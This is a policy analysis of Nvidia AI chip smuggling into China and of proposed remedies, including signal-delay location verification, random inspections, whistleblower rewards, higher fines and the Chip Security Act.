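For years Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic, which wanted tight controls, cited smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and packed graphics cards with live lobsters. Nvidia called these accounts "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", even though customs authorities had published photographs and documents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

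When Jensen Huang repeated the denial in May 2025, Singapore had already arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million of AI servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China in April and May that year. Huang's point about the weight of Nvidia's largest systems also looks weak. TechSpot mentions a report that a server with 72 Blackwell chips, apparently one of those systems, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

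*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspecting its data centres, because Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes. He still didn't believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that he attributed the smuggling he now acknowledged to "sources of leakages" in a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

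A better argument for Nvidia is that smuggling is small compared with its worldwide sales. Nvidia called the problem "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, after a security firm detected 32 restricted chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Epoch AI's 660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent without the smuggled chips, so another 3 percent would be a large addition.

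Nvidia has also said that building data centres from smuggled products is a losing proposition. The company doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well they work in large clusters without that support. Still, buyers who pay up to twice the original price must expect to get some use out of them.

### What does a rise in prosecutions mean?

The number of prosecutions depends on how much smuggling there is, what share of it investigators find, and how often prosecutors bring charges. If prosecutors bring two chip cases one year and six the next, smuggling may have tripled, or investigators may have found three times as large a share of it. Smuggling could even have halved if investigators found six times as large a share.

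Charges also come late. Prosecutors brought the Thailand case in March 2026 over an order placed in October 2023. If CBS's sources are right that dozens of investigations stalled in 2025, a year with few charges may reflect obstruction rather than less smuggling.

BIS could help separate these explanations by publishing the dates of the shipments in each case, how the case began, and how many agents were working on chips at the time. If cases doubled after BIS doubled the number of agents, the increase would be weak evidence of a change in smuggling. Resale prices would also help. If prosecutions and markups both rose while demand and lawful supply stayed the same, enforcement would probably be making chips scarcer.

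Random inspections would measure diversion more directly than BIS's usual checks on customers it already suspects. If BIS checked 300 randomly chosen shipments of advanced chips and found chips missing from 15, it could estimate that about 5 percent of all such shipments had missing chips, with a likely range of roughly 3 to 8 percent. Repeating the inspections each year would show whether diversion was rising, though they would miss smugglers who fooled the inspectors.

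Investigators could also estimate what share of smuggling networks they detect by comparing their files with press reports. If journalists independently found ten networks and BIS already had files on four, BIS was probably detecting around 40 percent. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the files on open cases are confidential.

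## What would make diversion easier to detect and punish?

Most of the weaknesses described so far have at least one possible remedy. The remedy closest to becoming law would require companies to check where their chips are after export.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | BIS's records mostly end with a chip's first journey | In the annual defence bill, which Congress hasn't passed |
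| Surprise checks on individual chips | Customers can prepare for inspections | Researchers have proposed them |
| More officers abroad | BIS makes few inspections | Depends on BIS's budget |
| Outside audits of sellers | Sellers profit from not asking questions | Senate staff recommended them in 2024, but BIS doesn't require them |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Insiders risk their jobs by coming forward | Two senators introduced a bill in 2025 |
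| Higher maximum fines | Some companies treat fines as a business cost | BIS has asked for them, but Congress would have to amend ECRA |
| Agreements with transit countries | BIS can't search or seize abroad | The administration can negotiate them |
| Deadlines, contact logs and case reports | Senior officials can delay cases without anyone noticing | BIS could adopt them itself |

### How location verification works

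Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip. The chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts one of Cedar's chips, which should be near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres from Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

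A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Satellite navigation wouldn't work as well, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak inside data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

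The method gives only a rough location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested a related technique on five rented processors, puts the precision between a metropolitan area and a continent. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China. It may not be enough in northern Vietnam, which borders China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near a restricted country's border need unusually accurate measurements. The test also can't show that Cedar has handed its servers to Dogwood's nearby subsidiary or rented them to Dogwood over the internet.

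### How smugglers could evade it

The simplest way to evade the test is to keep the chip offline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips can't reply until they are installed and connected to a network. The test would not have worked on the boxed chips that officials reportedly found in Malaysia, or on the H200s stored in Hong Kong. A smuggled chip in China might never reply, and someone would then have to find out whether it was stolen, broken or switched off.

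A smuggler could also use fast private cables to make a distant chip seem closer. This can fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that applies the speed-of-light limit. Taking over one of the trusted servers would be more effective, since the smuggler could then falsify the measurements.

A smuggler could also copy the chip's secret key to a decoy in Malaysia and send the real chip to China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory tools might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and they finish in an order that differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time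 from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

The program isn't ready to replace keys, however. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen adds only about 23 milliseconds to the minimum delay, so a smuggler could hide the move by making the program run 1 percent faster. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or its temperature changes.

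*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections.

### What it would cost

Location verification is cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The top of that annual range is about 5 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up on chips that don't reply could cost more than the measurements, because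 it requires investigators.

Nvidia already has some of the technology it would need to locate its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a location check based on signal delays, starting with its Blackwell chips. But customers choose whether to install the software, and smugglers have no reason to.

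In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

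### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 (the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). Chip-tracking requirements are now part of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released its text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

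The Chip Security Act allows alternatives to signal-delay checks. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, signal-delay checks, or another method that Commerce chooses. The committee's March version has similar options. Commerce could therefore use the act to build a strong system, but if it were reluctant, it could accept paperwork instead.

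*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the March version at length and raises two reasonable objections. One is that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced, which would give a customer time to prepare. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why advance notice matters.

The other objection is to the timetable. Commerce would have a year to require the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger methods and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, the stronger methods might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The requirement would apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover chips already abroad that stay where they are.

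The most useful part of the March version may be its reporting duty. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a check could not rule out that a chip had been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. BIS would then hear about missing chips even if it had not already suspected the customer. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after a resale. It also recommends having an independent, certified company run the servers, since a chipmaker might not want to discover that its customers were smugglers.

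### Objections about security, privacy and trust

Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A function that answers outside messages could give hackers another way in, and foreign customers may wonder what else it can do.

In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that the act "explicitly forbids" such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. This stops Commerce from citing the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid a company from building one.

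The privacy risk depends on how chips are tracked. A signal-delay check reveals a chip's approximate location without needing access to the data the chip is processing. A central register of every chip's owner would reveal more about companies' business, though ECRA already requires BIS to keep such information confidential.

Customers may also worry that location checks will lead to stricter controls. Foster plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also let the United States decide whether a foreign data centre could run, which buyers might reject even if they accept location checks.

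Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that tracking doesn't suit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Companies do resell servers and replace faulty parts, so an honest owner could trigger many false alarms. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one.

### Better inspections and more inspectors

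Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check chips that are still in boxes. BIS would choose a few chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or other office. Officials would examine the chips and return them.

Suppose Cedar has sent 60 percent of its chips to China and BIS asks it to produce five chosen at random. The chance that Cedar still has all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If only 5 percent of the chips were missing, Cedar would pass 77 percent of the time, so the test works best against large diversions.

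BIS would first need a register of chip serial numbers. It would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise falsely labelled chips. Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty ones. BIS could start in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

To improve ordinary visits, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch machines on, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of everyone who shows them around. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Live video tours would be cheaper than visits, but inspectors would have to give unpredictable instructions to guard against AI-generated footage.

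BIS also wants more officers abroad, and Kessler has requested an increase from 25 to 65. The 40 additional officers would cost roughly $19 million a year, based on the cost BIS gave for its enforcement posts in 2026, and probably more with housing and security. In fiscal 2025, when BIS had about 12 export control officers, each made about 135 checks on average. At that rate, 40 more could add about 5,400 checks a year, though the average may have fallen since BIS doubled its staff abroad. But host governments would have to let the officers in, and specialists in Washington would have to process the results faster than they do now.

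Independent auditors could do some of this work, although BIS has no system for accrediting them. An auditor paid by the company it inspects may be reluctant to report problems, so BIS would need to repeat some audits itself and ban auditors who missed obvious ones.

### Stronger checks by sellers

In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, urged BIS to make chip factories check their customers properly by confirming that the foundry due diligence rule still applied. He proposed that BIS do this either through guidance or by formally withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November but did not create the new requirement.

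The November rule requires sellers to check their customers, but no independent party has to confirm that they do so properly. In 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that BIS set standards for chip companies' compliance programmes and require regular outside reviews, which it could do under its existing powers.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist proposed that companies also notify BIS when they export, reexport or transfer ownership of controlled chips. Smugglers wouldn't file honest notices. But if Birch reported selling 100 servers to Cedar, and Cedar had only 40 and had reported no later sale, Cedar would have to explain where the other 60 went. BIS would need better software to find such gaps among thousands of notices.

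Honest sellers would have to spend time and money on these duties. Large manufacturers can spread the cost over many sales, while small resellers might stop handling advanced chips. That would reduce competition, but it would also leave BIS with fewer companies to watch.

### Paying whistleblowers

Many people can notice a smuggling operation before BIS does. A warehouse worker might see someone moving labels between servers, and an accountant might notice that the money came from Shenzhen. But they risk their jobs by speaking up, and some may face retaliation abroad.

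The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people whose information leads to large penalties for financial misconduct, usually with 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create a reward programme at BIS. Shepardson and Freifeld describe three chip measures in the defence bill, and the act isn't one of them.

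At the securities regulator's rates, an informant whose tip led to a fine like Applied Materials' $252 million would receive between $25 million and $76 million. An informant who reported Cedar might receive nothing, because BIS couldn't collect the fine. To attract informants inside shell companies, BIS would have to pay them from a common fund or reward them for helping officers seize chips.

Rewards would also attract weak and malicious tips, and agents who already have about 26 cases each would have to sort through them. A defence lawyer could tell a jury that a paid witness had a reason to exaggerate. BIS could manage these problems by paying only for information it can confirm from documents or inspections.

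### Raising the maximum fine

In February 2026 testimony, BIS enforcement head David Peters said the current penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the flat maximum of about $374,000 per violation with the maximum of $1.2 million for illegal arms exports (IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026)).

Raising the maximum fine to match the one for arms export violations would make little difference to large chip cases. BIS can already fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, so a flat maximum of $1.2 million would raise the limit only for transactions worth less than $600,000. The higher limit would matter for someone who ships a server or two at a time, or for violations involving cheap parts.

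Raising the fine as a multiple of the shipment's value would do more to deter smuggling. In the earlier smuggling model, a seller with a 50 percent markup breaks even if BIS catches 20 percent of shipments and fines the seller twice their value. If the fine were four times their value, the seller would break even at a catch rate of 11 percent. The larger fine would put more pressure on Birch, but Cedar could still leave it unpaid.

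### Agreements with Singapore, Malaysia and other countries

An agreement with Malaysia could help with several problems that BIS can't solve from Washington. Malaysia could share its customs records of advanced chips leaving for China and Hong Kong, seize servers before smugglers ship them out, and let American officers visit data centres at short notice.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. If Malaysia shared those notices with BIS, analysts could compare them with American export filings and find shipments that appear in only one set of records, though they would still miss smugglers who falsified both.

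The United States would have to offer something in return, such as faster licences for trusted data centres. It would also have to answer its partners' requests. Singapore's complaint about the Megaspeed case suggests that cooperation can fail on the American side, so an agreement should name contacts in both countries and set a deadline for replies.

Governments also have reasons to refuse. Malaysia wants investment in data centres and trades heavily with China. A government that let American officers enter warehouses at will might face criticism at home, so joint visits led by local officials would be easier to accept. If only Malaysia and Singapore signed, smugglers could move to another country, though they would need new warehouses, banks and buyers there.

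### Deadlines, contact logs and case reports

More evidence won't help if senior officials don't act on it. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the Senate Banking Committee that additions to the Entity List that year were on course to be the fewest in a decade. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he urged Congress to examine the pace of listings and whether BIS has the staff, expertise and intelligence support it needs.

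**Deadlines for listings.** The committee that decides on listings already has to vote within 30 days after its chair circulates a proposal. BIS could add deadlines of, say, 10 days for circulating the proposal and 30 days for publishing the result. Fixed deadlines could alert a suspect too early or encourage weak listings, so the departments should be able to agree on a delay. If only Commerce wanted a delay, it would have to give the others its reasons in writing.

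Senior officials could log every conversation they have with a company about an investigation, noting the date, the participants and what the company asked for. Such a log from August 2025 might have settled whether Kessler gave Nvidia permission to contact the agents. BIS shouldn't ban these conversations, because investigators need suppliers' help, but it could give the log to the inspector general immediately and publish a summary once the case was over. Officials could leave calls out, but they would risk being caught through phone records or the companies' own notes.

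**Case reports.** Twice a year, BIS could publish how many chip investigations it had opened, closed without action, sent to the Justice Department or settled. It should also publish how many open cases had seen no action from agents for six months. If dozens of cases did stall in 2025, the count of inactive cases would have risen sharply. To avoid exposing open cases, BIS could leave out companies and countries and publish the totals six months late. The inspector general would need to check the figures, because BIS could otherwise make them look better by relabelling stalled investigations as preliminary leads.

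These changes would cost much less than hiring new inspectors, but BIS's leaders have little incentive to adopt them, so Congress would probably have to write them into law.

### Would tighter enforcement cost American companies sales?

Some industry groups fear that tracking would reduce American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Extra checks delay deliveries, and some foreign buyers won't want equipment that reports to another country. If they bought from Huawei instead, the company would gain money and experience, and more programmers would learn to use its chips.

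Huawei can't yet replace many of those sales. Feith cites an estimate that in 2026 it will make chips equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, compared with about 6.9 million for American companies. He also argues that China built strong solar, battery and electric car industries without comparable American export controls, so selling it more chips wouldn't stop it from developing its own. These are good replies for the next few years, but they don't show that Huawei's output will stay so low.

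Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking could increase sales. According to the CAIS Action Fund, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which help smugglers. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more exports. Companies that support the bill also say it would not hurt their foreign sales. But honest buyers would benefit only if BIS relaxed something in return, for example by granting licences faster to Malaysian data centres whose chips regularly pass the test. Otherwise they would face tracking on top of the November licence requirement.

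The direct commercial loss from stopping smugglers would be small. Smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power on Epoch AI's central estimate, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell most of them to other buyers. The larger risk is that honest customers will find American chips too troublesome to buy. That risk depends on how quickly BIS handles their applications and how many false alarms the checks produce.
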